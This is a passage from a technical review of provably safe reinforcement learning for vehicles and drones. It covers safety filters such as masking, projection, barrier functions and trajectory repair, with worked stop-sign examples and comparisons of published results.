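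The main test used a scene from recorded motorway traffic in which a vehicle pauses during a lane change and then suddenly cuts in. Yang and colleagues ran it 33 times for each planner, with different initial distances:

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed assumed for others | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Limits of ±3 m/s², with contingency plan | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
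| Learned limits, no contingency plan | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Learned limits, with contingency plan | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

The combined method was almost as fast as the planner that assumed constant speeds, and it had no collisions. Neither learned limits nor a contingency plan achieved both alone. The comparison is not exact, because the third planner used different optimisation software. No collisions in 33 runs of one scene would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9%. The worst-case planner used no traffic rules to narrow its predictions, so its low speed is weak evidence about Koschi's method.

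The learned limits weaken the guarantee considerably. Yang and colleagues prove safety only while other vehicles stay within the learned ellipses, and for continuous driving they also require the ellipses to stay unchanged for longer than the planning horizon. A driver who suddenly brakes harder than before violates both conditions, at a time when the car needs the guarantee. Starting with an ellipse that contains the worst case would solve this, but the program would never learn tighter limits because the ellipse can only grow.

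Contingency planning avoids this weakness because it works with any limits. The second trajectory could avoid Koschi's rule-based areas, which would preserve the guarantee towards everyone who follows the rules. The first could still rely on likely behaviour. Neither Koschi nor Yang and colleagues tested this combination, so it is unknown how much it would reduce speed.

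## How does a state set correct an agent's action?

Winning sets and verified plans determine which states are acceptable. But an agent proposes actions, so at every step a program has to check whether the proposed action is acceptable and, if it isn't, replace it with another.

### From safe states to safe actions

Let S be the set of states in which the machine has to stay, such as a winning set or an inner approximation of one. The safe action set in state x is

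A(x) = {a : f(x, a, w) ∈ S for every w in W},

where W is the set of possible disturbances, as before. If S is a controlled invariant set, A(x) contains at least one action for every x in S, so a machine that starts in S never runs out of acceptable actions.

Suppose our car is 36 m from the 10 m/s sign and travels at 20 m/s. Every 0.5 s it chooses a new acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s². It is in the winning set, because 20² = 400 is less than 100 + 10 × 36 = 460. An acceleration a takes it to a speed of 20 + 0.5a and a distance of 26 − 0.125a, and this next state is in the winning set if

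(20 + 0.5a)² ≤ 100 + 10(26 − 0.125a).

The inequality holds for every a from −5 to about −1.93 m/s², so this range is the safe action set. If the agent proposes a = 0, the program has to reject it. The car would break no rule during the next half second, but it would then be 26 m from the sign and need 30 m to slow down.

Small disturbances can matter a lot. Suppose the real acceleration may differ from the chosen one by up to 0.2 m/s². The car can then rely on only 4.8 m/s² of braking, which shrinks the winning set to v² ≤ 100 + 9.6d. The chosen acceleration must also work for the worst error. Together, these effects move the limit from −1.93 to −2.65 m/s².

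For realistic machines, a program computes a set that contains every possible next state, called an outer approximation, and accepts the action only if the whole set lies in S. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) explains that this gives an inner approximation of the safe action set. The program may reject safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one, provided that S contains no losing states. If the outer approximation is too loose, the program may reject every action.

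Walter and colleagues store their sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all the points we can reach from a centre by adding between −1 and 1 times each vector in a list of generators. Checking exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Walter and colleagues therefore use a simpler linear test, which can miss a containment but never gives a false positive.

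### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found 47 works that guarantee safety both during and after training, and sorted them by how they change the agent's action. For our car and a proposal of a = 0, the three methods give different results:

| Method | What the program needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, with −5, −2.5, 0 and 2 as the possible actions | A verdict on every action before the agent chooses | The agent chooses between −5 and −2.5 |
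| Replacement by a backup controller | A verdict on the proposed action, and one verified action | −5 |
| Projection | A description of the safe action set and a measure of distance | −1.93 |

Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If the agent's network gives four actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and the last two are unsafe, the program sets those two to zero and rescales the others to 0.25 and 0.75. The safety check on each action can be exact, but the agent can choose only from the listed actions, so the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more although 1.93 m/s² would be enough. The program also has to check the whole list at every step. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) used masking in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, where they compared planned motions with the areas that other traffic could occupy.

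If the actions are continuous, the program cannot go through a list of them. Krasowski and colleagues compress the full range of actions into the safe range. For our car, this maps the range from −5 to 2 onto the range from −5 to −1.93, so a proposal of 0 becomes −2.80. It also changes proposals that were already safe, for example from −2.5 to −3.90. Their version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, which is impossible here because the centre of the full range, −1.5, is unsafe. The compression would be safe without this condition, but with several action variables the program still has to fit a box inside the safe action set, and the agent can no longer take any safe action outside that box.

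Replacing the agent's action is the least demanding correction. The program checks the proposed action and, if the check fails, executes one from a backup controller. It can also draw a random action from the verified set, but then it has to compute that set. Krasowski and colleagues consider a backup controller the only feasible option when there is no time for this. Alshiekh and colleagues built a shield that also lets the agent rank several actions and executes the highest-ranked safe one.

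Projection solves an optimisation problem to find the action in A(x) that is closest to the proposed one. This requires a meaningful distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as "change lane" and "stop".

Projection makes the smallest correction at the current step, which does not always give the smallest correction overall. If the agent keeps proposing an acceleration of 0, projection first makes the car brake at 1.93 m/s², which takes it exactly to the edge of the winning set. From there, the car has to brake at the full 5 m/s² until the sign. The backup controller brakes fully for two seconds, and the car slows to 10 m/s with 6 m left before the sign. A sensible driver would brake at a steady 4.2 m/s² from the start. All three ways of braking comply with the rule.

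A program can also project without having computed the winning set. It searches for a sequence of actions that starts close to the proposed action, keeps the system in safe states and brings it to a small set known to be invariant. The machine executes the first action, and the program then searches again. If a search fails, the machine continues with the previous sequence. When obstacles move, the final set can change over time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to ensure that a safe action always exists in that case.

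### Projection with polynomial zonotopes

An ordinary reachable set does not record which action leads to which state. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) preserve this connection by adding the action to the state as an extra variable that stays constant over time. The computation starts from the current state paired with every permitted action, so it yields a single reachable set for all actions.

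They store this set as a polynomial zonotope, which contains all points of the form

c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ.

Here c is a fixed point, and gᵢ and hⱼ are generators. The factors α and β lie between −1 and 1, and each mᵢ(α) is a product of powers of the α factors, such as α₁ or α₁α₂. The α factors encode the action. The β factors cover what the agent doesn't control, namely disturbances, measurement errors and the error from approximating the machine's motion by polynomials. Products such as α₁α₂ are necessary because actions interact, as when a car's sideways movement depends on both its speed and its steering. Fixing the α factors leaves a set of points that contains every state the machine can reach with that action.

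Our car has one action, which we can write as a = −1.5 + 3.5α. Suppose its distance measurement may be wrong by up to 0.5 m. After half a second,

d' = 26.19 − 0.44α + 0.5β

v' = 19.25 + 1.75α.

The method needs unsafe regions with flat boundaries, so we use the inner approximation v ≤ 10 + d/3 from the first section and treat everything above it as unsafe. The car has to stay below this line even for β = −1, when it is closer to the sign than measured. This requires α ≤ −0.363, or a ≤ −2.77 m/s². With the exact, curved boundary, the limit would be −2.17 m/s², and the straight-line approximation tightens the limit more than the measurement error does.

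In general, an unsafe region is a polytope, which consists of the points x that satisfy several linear inequalities pᵀx ≤ b. The machine avoids the region if it violates at least one of them whatever the β factors are. For a given inequality, that means

pᵀc + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) pᵀgᵢ − Σⱼ |pᵀhⱼ| > b.

The last sum is the worst-case contribution of the β factors. Kochdumper and colleagues prove that an action meeting such a condition cannot lead into the region. The program needs one condition for each combination of an obstacle and a short time interval in which the reachable set touches that obstacle.

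The projection problem is to minimise ‖α − α*‖², where α* is the proposed action, while violating at least one inequality for each such combination. The program must therefore choose which inequalities to violate, which can mean choosing between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. It represents this choice with binary variables, which makes the problem a mixed-integer one. Such problems are NP-hard in general. To save time, the program can enclose each polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one, which makes the conditions linear. Every solution of this simpler problem is also safe in the original one, but the simpler problem may exclude some safe actions.

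Holding one action for the whole planning horizon would often leave no safe choice, so the researchers usually split the horizon into segments with separate actions. They execute only the beginning of the plan, then compute a new one. They tested the method in four settings.

An agent trained in simulation drove a model racing car about half a metre long. The car crashed into an obstacle without projection but reached its goal with projection. The optimisation took 0.14 s on average. The bounds on disturbances and measurement errors came from recordings of the car.

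The largest test covered 2,000 traffic scenarios, with set-based prediction of the other vehicles:

| Agent | Collisions | Goal reached | Mean optimisation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | 10 | 95.35% | – |
| With projection | 0 | 96.25% | 43 ms |
| With projection, similar conditions merged | 0 | 96.20% | 35 ms |

In another test, a simulated drone had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region. An agent penalised for violations during training still entered the region, while two agents with projection stayed out. The optimisation took only 4 ms because the safe region was convex, which removed any left-or-right choices.

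In the last comparison, a drone had to fly through 100 tunnels with random obstacles. A rival method that looks for safe actions by random sampling changed the agent's chosen speed by 1.22 m/s on average, and projection changed it slightly less, by 1.13 m/s. Both methods had to correct 5,078 of 5,760 actions (88%), so the agent contributed little of its own.

The traffic result is good, but the proof does not guarantee it. The planning horizon was 0.8 s, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 16 m. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. The proof therefore shows that each plan is safe until it ends, but not that another safe plan will exist after that. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a fail-safe planner or making every plan end with the machine stopped in a safe state.

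### Barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the reachable set altogether. It is a function h(x) that is at least zero exactly on the set we want to stay in, and the filter requires

ḣ(x, a) ≥ −γ h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the machine never leaves the set. In many vehicle models the action enters the motion linearly. The requirement is then a linear inequality in a, and finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly.

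For our car, the winning set gives h = 100 + 10d − v², so ḣ = −2v(5 + a). At 36 m and 20 m/s, h is 60, and the filter requires a ≤ 1.5γ − 5. With γ = 3, it allows any acceleration up to −0.5 m/s². This limit would keep the car in the winning set if the car could adjust its acceleration continuously, but it holds each choice for 0.5 s, and at −0.5 m/s² it would leave the set within that time.

For this reason, Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, derives an upper bound on γ of 1 divided by the step length, which is 2 here. The filter then requires a ≤ −2, close to the exact limit of −1.93. The bound is approximate because the derivation assumes that ḣ stays constant during a step. A smaller γ is safer but makes the car brake earlier and can leave no action that satisfies all the constraints.

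The example works because we already knew the winning set. With an unsuitable h, the car can reach a state in which no available action meets the requirement. Wang considers a motorway agent that directly sets a car's acceleration and turning rate. The function for the vehicle ahead is the gap to it minus the difference between the two vehicles' braking distances, so it comes from the invariably safe states of the previous section. Wang simplifies it by assuming that both vehicles brake equally hard and that the reaction time is zero.

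The function for speed, which is simpler still, is the limit in the current lane minus the car's speed. It would not slow our car before the sign, and its value would suddenly drop to −10 at the sign. This is harmless on a motorway with a constant limit, but it shows that a designer who uses a barrier function still has to work backwards from the violation.

### Repairing a whole trajectory

Many agents and planners propose several seconds of motion at once. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair* describes a program that corrects such a proposal by keeping the original trajectory for as long as possible and changing only the rest.

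The stop-sign rule shows how this works. In one recorded scene, a car was due to cross the stop line without waiting, after 15 steps of 0.2 s. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It breaks the rule into alternatives, any one of which would satisfy it. For instance, the car could stay behind the line throughout the plan, or it could have waited long enough already.
2. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, picks an alternative. It first tries those that seem easiest to bring about. In the example, its first choice depended on the past, which no manoeuvre can change. Its second was to stay behind the line.
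3. The program looks for the latest step at which a simple manoeuvre, such as full braking, could still achieve this. Here it was step 12.
4. From that step on, it computes the rule-compliant reachable sets, extracts a driving corridor and finds a comfortable trajectory inside it.
5. It checks the finished trajectory against the rule. If any of these steps fails, the solver excludes this alternative and tries another.

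The check is essential because a trajectory inside the corridor can still violate the rule slightly. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* compares the method with two planners that start again from scratch:

| | Two motorway rules | Stop line | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in one scene: repair | 127 ms | 88 ms | 193 ms |
| Time in one scene: mixed-integer planner | 1,708 ms | 699 ms | 2,401 ms |
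| Time in one scene: sampling planner | 1,408 ms | 218 ms | 1,812 ms |
| Success rate: repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Success rate: mixed-integer planner | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Success rate: sampling planner | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

The success rates come from 150 randomly chosen scenes. The mixed-integer planner did poorly on the priority rule partly because the set-up enlarged the area where two vehicles' paths cross so much that often no solution remained. The speed advantage is harder to attribute to the set-up.

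A successful repair proves that the plan complies with the rules until it ends, provided other traffic moves as predicted. However, the program may report that no repair exists when one does. Where at least one of several alternatives must hold at each moment, the program requires the same alternative to hold throughout, so it can overlook trajectories that switch between them. It also considers only a few manoeuvres when it decides where to start the change.

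### Projecting into a driving corridor

Krasowski and Althoff's proposal would project a learned agent's actions into the forward sets behind driving corridors, which are outer approximations.

The car is again at 36 m and 20 m/s, but the corridor's model now assumes it can brake at 6 m/s², while the real car can manage only 5 m/s². We also remove from the corridor all states from which the modelled car could no longer comply. The agent proposes a = 0, which leads to 26 m and 20 m/s. The modelled car needs 25 m to slow down, so this state is in the corridor and projection leaves the action unchanged. Half a second later, the closest action that stays in the corridor is to brake at 5.36 m/s². The real car can't brake that hard, so it passes the sign at 11.8 m/s or more.

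Every action in this example passed the projection until the violation was unavoidable, so projecting into an outer approximation does not by itself prove that the agent will comply with the rules. A designer can add that proof in several ways.

One option is to require the next state to lie in an inner approximation of the winning set as well. With the line v ≤ 10 + d/3, the projected action is −2.46 m/s², which is safe. It leaves the car at 18.8 m/s and 26.3 m from the sign. At the following step, even full braking takes the car above the line, although it can still meet the speed limit at the sign. This happens because the states below the line are all winning but do not form a controlled invariant set. The designer therefore needs either an invariant inner approximation or a backup strategy, such as full braking, that works from every state in the approximation.

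The corridor and the inner approximation can also conflict, when some actions keep the car in one or the other but no action keeps it in both. The program then has to give up the corridor, because the guarantee depends on the inner approximation. The corridor determines which manoeuvre is chosen, such as passing on the left.

Another way is to project a whole trajectory and check the result, as trajectory repair does. If the check uses the real car's limits and allows for disturbances, it proves compliance up to the end of the plan. A plan to hold 20 m/s for half a second would pass even if the car could not comply afterwards, so the plan must also end in a state from which the car can keep complying.

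A fail-safe plan like Koschi's provides such an ending if it also complies with the rules. If our car holds its speed and then brakes fully, it passes the sign at 11.8 m/s, so the program rejects a = 0. If it first slows at −2.5 m/s² for half a second, full braking takes it past the sign at 9.4 m/s, and the program accepts the action. With this plan in reserve, the corridor only guides the search, and an error in it can waste time or reduce comfort but cannot cause a violation. This seems the most practical way to complete the proposal, because fast programs for computing corridors already exist, but invariant inner approximations for a full set of traffic rules do not.

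Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR*, let an agent choose a car's sideways position and turn this into a trajectory. If the trajectory's speed or sideways position leaves the range of the reachable set at some time step, the program moves the value to the nearest end of the range and fits a new curve. The speed curve can meet only one such intermediate correction at a time, so a later correction can undo an earlier one. The corrected trajectory is the starting point for an optimisation that again uses the set to limit the car's position. The program rounds the set's edges outwards to a grid, which makes the set an outer approximation. The set excludes collisions and high-risk areas but does not represent formal traffic rules. The procedure does not prove that the car remains safe after the plan ends.

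*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* (Wang and Althoff, 2023) supplies the missing proof that the agent avoids collisions. The agent's action describes an intended trajectory, which a safety layer changes to the closest safe one. The layer combines outer approximations of the car's reachable sets with inner approximations of the invariably safe sets and with fail-safe trajectories, so the guarantee has no time limit. Wang and Althoff contrast this with Kochdumper and colleagues' driving experiment, which guaranteed safety only up to the planning horizon. In their own method, the reachable sets exclude collisions and leaving the road. The method uses traffic rules to predict other vehicles' behavior, but the set definitions contain no specification automaton for the car's own duties, such as waiting at a stop line.

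Trajectory repair uses that automaton, the corridor and the final check, but it searches for a comfortable trajectory that departs from the original as late as possible, rather than for the closest compliant action. None of these systems combines corridors from formalised traffic rules, projection of a learned agent's actions and a guarantee beyond the planning horizon. It is unclear whether anyone has built one that does.

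## What does correction do to learning?

A program that corrects an agent's actions also changes what the agent can learn. If the agent chooses to hold its speed but the program makes the car brake, the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose. A designer can add the program after training, treat it as part of the agent's environment during training, or build it into the policy.

### Adding the safeguard after training

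Adding the safeguard after training is simplest because training needs no changes, and the guarantee is just as strong. But the agent may have learned to rely on states or actions that the safeguard rules out. Walter and colleagues point out that it can then perform worse or even fail, because it never learned a safe alternative. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds that frequent or large corrections can take the machine far from its intended behaviour. Krasowski and Althoff's ship agents also performed worse when verification began only after training.

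Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compared adding a safeguard after training with having it active during training. They used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to follow a loop rising above a permitted ceiling. The safeguard added after training kept the drone below the ceiling in all 1,000 test flights. Training with the safeguard active was just as safe and reduced tracking errors by 41 to 45%. Part of this gain may have other causes, because the policy trained with the safeguard started as a copy of the other policy and trained for longer, and the researchers picked the best-tracking of ten runs.

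They also switched off the safeguard after training with it, and the drone crossed the ceiling in every flight. The policy had learned to follow the loop with the corrections in place, so the safeguard has to stay on after training.

### Why the gradient can vanish

Many agents with continuous actions consist of two networks. The actor is the policy π. The critic estimates q(x, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state x. For a deterministic policy, training changes the actor's parameters θ in the direction

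∇θ π(x) · ∇a q(x, a), with a = π(x).

The first factor is how the action changes with the parameters, and the second is how the critic's estimate changes with the action.

Let Φ(x, a) be the safe action that projection, the correction to the nearest safe action, substitutes for a. If the safeguard is part of the environment, the formula stays the same, and the critic learns the value of proposed actions. If the safeguard is part of the policy, the critic learns only the value of executed actions, and the chain rule adds a factor:

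∇θ π(x) · ∇a Φ(x, a) · ∇q(x, Φ(x, a)).

The car from the previous section is 36 m from the sign at 20 m/s, and its safe actions range from −5 to −1.93 m/s². Proposals of −1, 0 and 2 are all corrected to −1.93, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. An exact environment-side critic gives all these proposals the same value, so its slope is zero. On the policy side, Φ is constant over these proposals, so ∇aΦ is zero. Neither gradient points towards steady braking at 4.2 m/s², even if that would earn more.

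With several action variables, the projection usually removes only part of the gradient. If one linear constraint with unit normal n is active, the derivative of the projection is I − nnᵀ, which removes the gradient's component along n and keeps the rest. At a corner of the safe action set, where several constraints are active, the projection removes more components.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a quadrotor in one fixed state, where the best action was safe. After 50 updates without a safeguard, the policy reached that action. With an environment-side safeguard, it ended up proposing an unsafe action, and projecting that proposal did not give the best action. With a policy-side safeguard, it made no progress in the direction of the projection.

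The environment-side problem depends on the critic's accuracy. Real critics are approximate, and their errors can leave some slope where an exact critic would be flat. The policy-side loss occurs regardless of the critic's accuracy, so Markgraf and colleagues expected it to do more harm.

Agents that draw their actions at random can learn without a slope, by making an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. If the car's agent draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², about 3% of its proposals fall in the safe set, and the agent can learn from them how much reward harder braking brings. For algorithms such as A2C, which draw actions at random and learn only the value of states, Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements of the safeguard produce identical updates.

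They also prove that, for any algorithm, the best achievable return is the same for both placements. In both, the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to a safe action, and the safe action to the next state. The placements differ only in where the boundary between agent and environment falls in this sequence.

### Safeguarding the policy or the environment

The usual environment-side remedy for aliasing subtracts a penalty w‖a − Φ(x, a)‖² from the reward, where w is a weight. On the policy side, a designer can add the same quantity to the actor's loss for each sample. Markgraf and colleagues propose a third remedy, a penalty critic, which is an extra network that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties.

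If the car's agent keeps proposing an acceleration of 0, it incurs a penalty of 3.7w at the first step and 25w at each of the next three, when the car has to brake at 5 m/s². The per-sample loss at the first step includes only the 3.7w and moves the proposal no further than −1.93 m/s². A reward penalty or a penalty critic also includes the later corrections, so it can train the agent to brake harder from the start.

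Markgraf and colleagues tested these options on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each variant seven times with TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, and tried four values of w between 0.1 and 2. The table gives mean returns, where higher is better, with the best w for each remedy:

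| Safeguard | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy, per-sample loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

The policy-side safeguard did clearly worse in three tasks without a remedy, partly because several runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the environment-side safeguard with a reward penalty in every task, according to the researchers' statistical tests. However, the researchers chose the best of four weights after seeing the results, which favours the variants with remedies, and results varied widely between runs. The per-sample figures for the energy task also appear unchanged in the results for A2C, so one set was probably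 copied by mistake.

Penalties can make an agent too cautious. The pendulum's safeguard rarely intervened even without a penalty, yet a penalty weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the energy task, a weight of 1 eliminated all interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. Designers who rely on penalties for safety also have difficulty choosing the weight, but with the safeguard, a bad choice reduces only performance.

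With A2C, a reward penalty improved the pendulum's return from −177 to −24.6, and a per-sample loss improved it to −7.1. In the navigation task, where the best actions lie close to the obstacles, every remedy made A2C slightly worse.

Policy-side training took about 3.6 to 12.5 times as long, because the program must differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update. Markgraf and colleagues therefore consider the plain environment-side safeguard a strong baseline, especially where a penalty is hard to scale.

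*SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work with people, replaces the projection during training with a softer version that penalises constraint violations with a coefficient κ. For our car, the softened action has a slope of 1/(1 + κ) with respect to an unsafe proposal, or 0.1 for κ = 9, so some gradient remains. *SAGE* raises κ during training to bring the softened action closer to the constraints, but this also weakens the gradient.

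*Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) addresses the separate problem that the nearest safe action may not be the best one. It weights the distance by the curvature of the critic's estimate, so that the correction makes the largest changes to the action variables that matter least for the reward. In a simulated quadrotor task, this lost less value than ordinary projection. The weighting would make no difference for our car, which has only one action variable.

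### Gradients through a simulator

Some agents train in a differentiable simulator, where a program can calculate how the reward depends on each action. These analytic gradients usually vary less than gradients estimated from samples, so agents often need less experience to learn from them. Walter and colleagues were the first to combine them with provably safe correction. If aₛ is the corrected action, x' the next state and r the reward, then

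∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂aₛ + ∂r/∂x' · ∂x'/∂aₛ) · ∂aₛ/∂a.

The bracket contains the action's direct effect on the reward and its effect through the next state. The last factor is the derivative of the safeguard, so the whole expression loses the part of the gradient that projection removes. Walter and colleagues prove that this derivative never has full rank when the proposed action is unsafe.

An alternative called the ray mask moves every action towards the centre of the safe action set, by an amount that depends on its distance from the centre. Its derivative has full rank wherever it exists, apart from a tiny region around the centre. In its linear version, the ray mask also changes safe actions considerably. Walter and colleagues therefore designed a hyperbolic version that leaves safe actions closer to where they were and moves unsafe ones to just inside the boundary. For our car:

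| Safeguard | Proposal 0 becomes | Slope at 0 | Proposal −2.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −1.93 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Linear ray mask | −2.49 | 0.28 | −3.19 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | −1.96 | 0.04 | −2.61 |

They trained agents on pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks with ten random seeds each. SHAC uses analytic gradients, while SAC and PPO are common algorithms that learn from samples and had the safeguard in their environment. The table compares mean returns, which are comparable only within a task:

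| Task and algorithm | No safeguard | Projection | Linear ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum, SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor, SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor, SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor, PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Energy, SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Energy, SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
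| Energy, PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

The safeguard's effect on learning depended on the algorithm. It helped PPO in both balancing tasks, where safe states lie close to the goal and the safeguard guides exploration. SAC, however, failed on the pendulum when the safeguard was used. Walter and colleagues attribute this to SAC's reliance on the probabilities of the actions it chooses, because the safeguard then changes those actions without passing the change back to SAC.

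The pendulum has only one action variable, so projection can remove SHAC's entire gradient. Two of ten SHAC runs with projection never converged, compared with one without a safeguard and none with the linear ray mask. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the averages in the table don't reflect such failures because they exclude runs that got stuck.

Adding the squared correction to the loss brought projection roughly level with unsafe training. The hyperbolic ray mask with the same loss term did best on the quadrotor. Walter and colleagues also tried passing the gradient through the linear ray mask as if the mask's derivative were the identity matrix. This gives the right direction if the best action is safe, but otherwise it can lead to the wrong point on the boundary, and 5 of 30 runs got stuck. *SAFTER* (2026) tests the same substitution for projection. On the pendulum, projection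 made training 4.5 to 5.1 times slower, and the ray mask made it 7.5 to 9.9 times slower.

### Does a safeguard limit the best possible performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a safeguard need not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. They assume the following:

- Every training episode starts in the winning set for the rule "never fail".
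- The system and its rewards follow the same laws at all times, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter φ exists, which also stays the same over time. It turns every proposal into an action that is sure to keep the system in the winning set, and it leaves actions that already do so unchanged.

With the filter in place, the best achievable value V satisfies

V(x) = maxₐ { r(x, φ(x, a)) + γ E[V(x')] },

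where γ is again the discount factor and E the expected value over the next states x' that φ(x, a) can lead to. For the best policy that never fails, the same equation holds without φ, but the maximum covers only safe actions. The filter can output every safe action, because the agent only has to propose it, and it can output nothing else. Both maxima therefore cover the same actions. Each equation has exactly one solution because γ is below 1, so the values are equal.

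For our car, the agent can propose accelerations from −5 to 2 m/s², but the filter limits executed actions to between −5 and −1.93. The agent can obtain any action in that range by proposing it, so the best achievable return does not depend on how the filter corrects other proposals. The result therefore covers both projection and replacement by a backup controller.

Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm that converges on all problems of this kind still converges with the filter, because the filtered problem is of the same kind. But an agent that follows a deterministic gradient may have no such guarantee even without the filter, so it can still stall as described above, although the best safe policy is available to it.

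For traffic, the assumption that the filter depends only on the state is demanding, because the state has to include the other vehicles and the specification automaton's state. If the filter falls back on a stored fail-safe plan, the state has to include that plan too. Otherwise the filter could correct the same proposed action differently in what looks like the same state.

The theorem also requires the exact winning set, and engineers usually have only an inner approximation. The maximum then covers fewer actions, and the agent learns at best the optimal policy within the smaller set. The loss in performance depends on which states the set leaves out. With the exact set, a car that may drive at up to 20 m/s needs at least 5.5 s for the last 100 m before the sign. The wet-road set, v² ≤ 100 + 8d, raises this minimum only to about 5.6 s. The set of all states at 10 m/s or less is also controlled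 invariant, but it raises the minimum to 10 s, however long the agent trains. A set that excluded the left lane would make overtaking impossible.

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast along a circle inside walls in the other. The robot has at least 40 observed variables, too many to compute the winning set, so they trained networks to approximate the set and to provide a fallback policy.

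One filter relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but two algorithms trained without a filter had more. The other filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated robot came to a safe stop. It had no violations in five runs per task. Agents with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered ones.

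Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so these results show that approximate filters can work well. The violation counts also exclude the two million simulated steps used to train the fallback policy.

### Projecting onto a set defined by a backup policy

If a small set reduces performance, a designer can try to enlarge it without computing the winning set. Yun and colleagues start with a small base set around an equilibrium, such as a drone's hover, and a simple controller that provably keeps the system in that set. They then train a backup policy to reach the base set safely. The states from which this policy reaches the base set within time T without leaving the permitted region form a controlled invariant set.

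For our car, the base set could be all states at 10 m/s or less, with full braking as the backup policy. With T = 2 s, the set then contains every winning state up to 20 m/s. With T = 1 s, it extends only to 15 m/s. If the backup policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the condition before the sign becomes v² ≤ 100 + 5d, and for T = 2 s the highest speed in the set falls to 15 m/s. A poor backup policy makes the set smaller but not unsafe, so nobody has to verify the network that represents the policy. Koschi's fail-safe plans use the same idea.

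The backup policy trains on a value of βᴺ if it reaches the base set safely in N steps and 0 if it fails, where β is a discount factor below 1. This rewards safe arrival, and rewards it more when it is faster. In a second phase, the task policy trains through a projection layer. At each step, the layer simulates the backup policy and calculates how a small change in the current state would affect the simulated trajectory. This gives linear constraints on the action, similar to those of a barrier function, and the layer finds the nearest action that satisfies them.

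Yun and colleagues compared learned backup policies with hand-designed ones. Besides the quadrotor, they used a simple vehicle that had to follow a winding path partly outside its permitted lane:

| | Hand-designed backup | Learned backup |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: share of test region from which the backup succeeds | 23% | 33% |
| Vehicle: sideways tracking error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor: share of test states from which the backup succeeds | 60% | 84% |
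| Quadrotor: position tracking error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |

All four versions stayed safe in all 10,000 test episodes, so the larger sets improved performance without reducing safety. When the researchers extended the vehicle's backup time from 1 s to 3 s, the set covered 98% of the winning set they had computed on a grid, although they checked this at only one speed.

The quadrotor has ten state variables, about twice the practical limit for grid methods. The computation needed to simulate the backup and its sensitivities grows with the cube of the number of state variables, rather than exponentially. Adding two walls to the ceiling increased the number of constraints from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 ms. Training the task policy took 12.75 hours with the ceiling alone and 14.4 hours with the walls.

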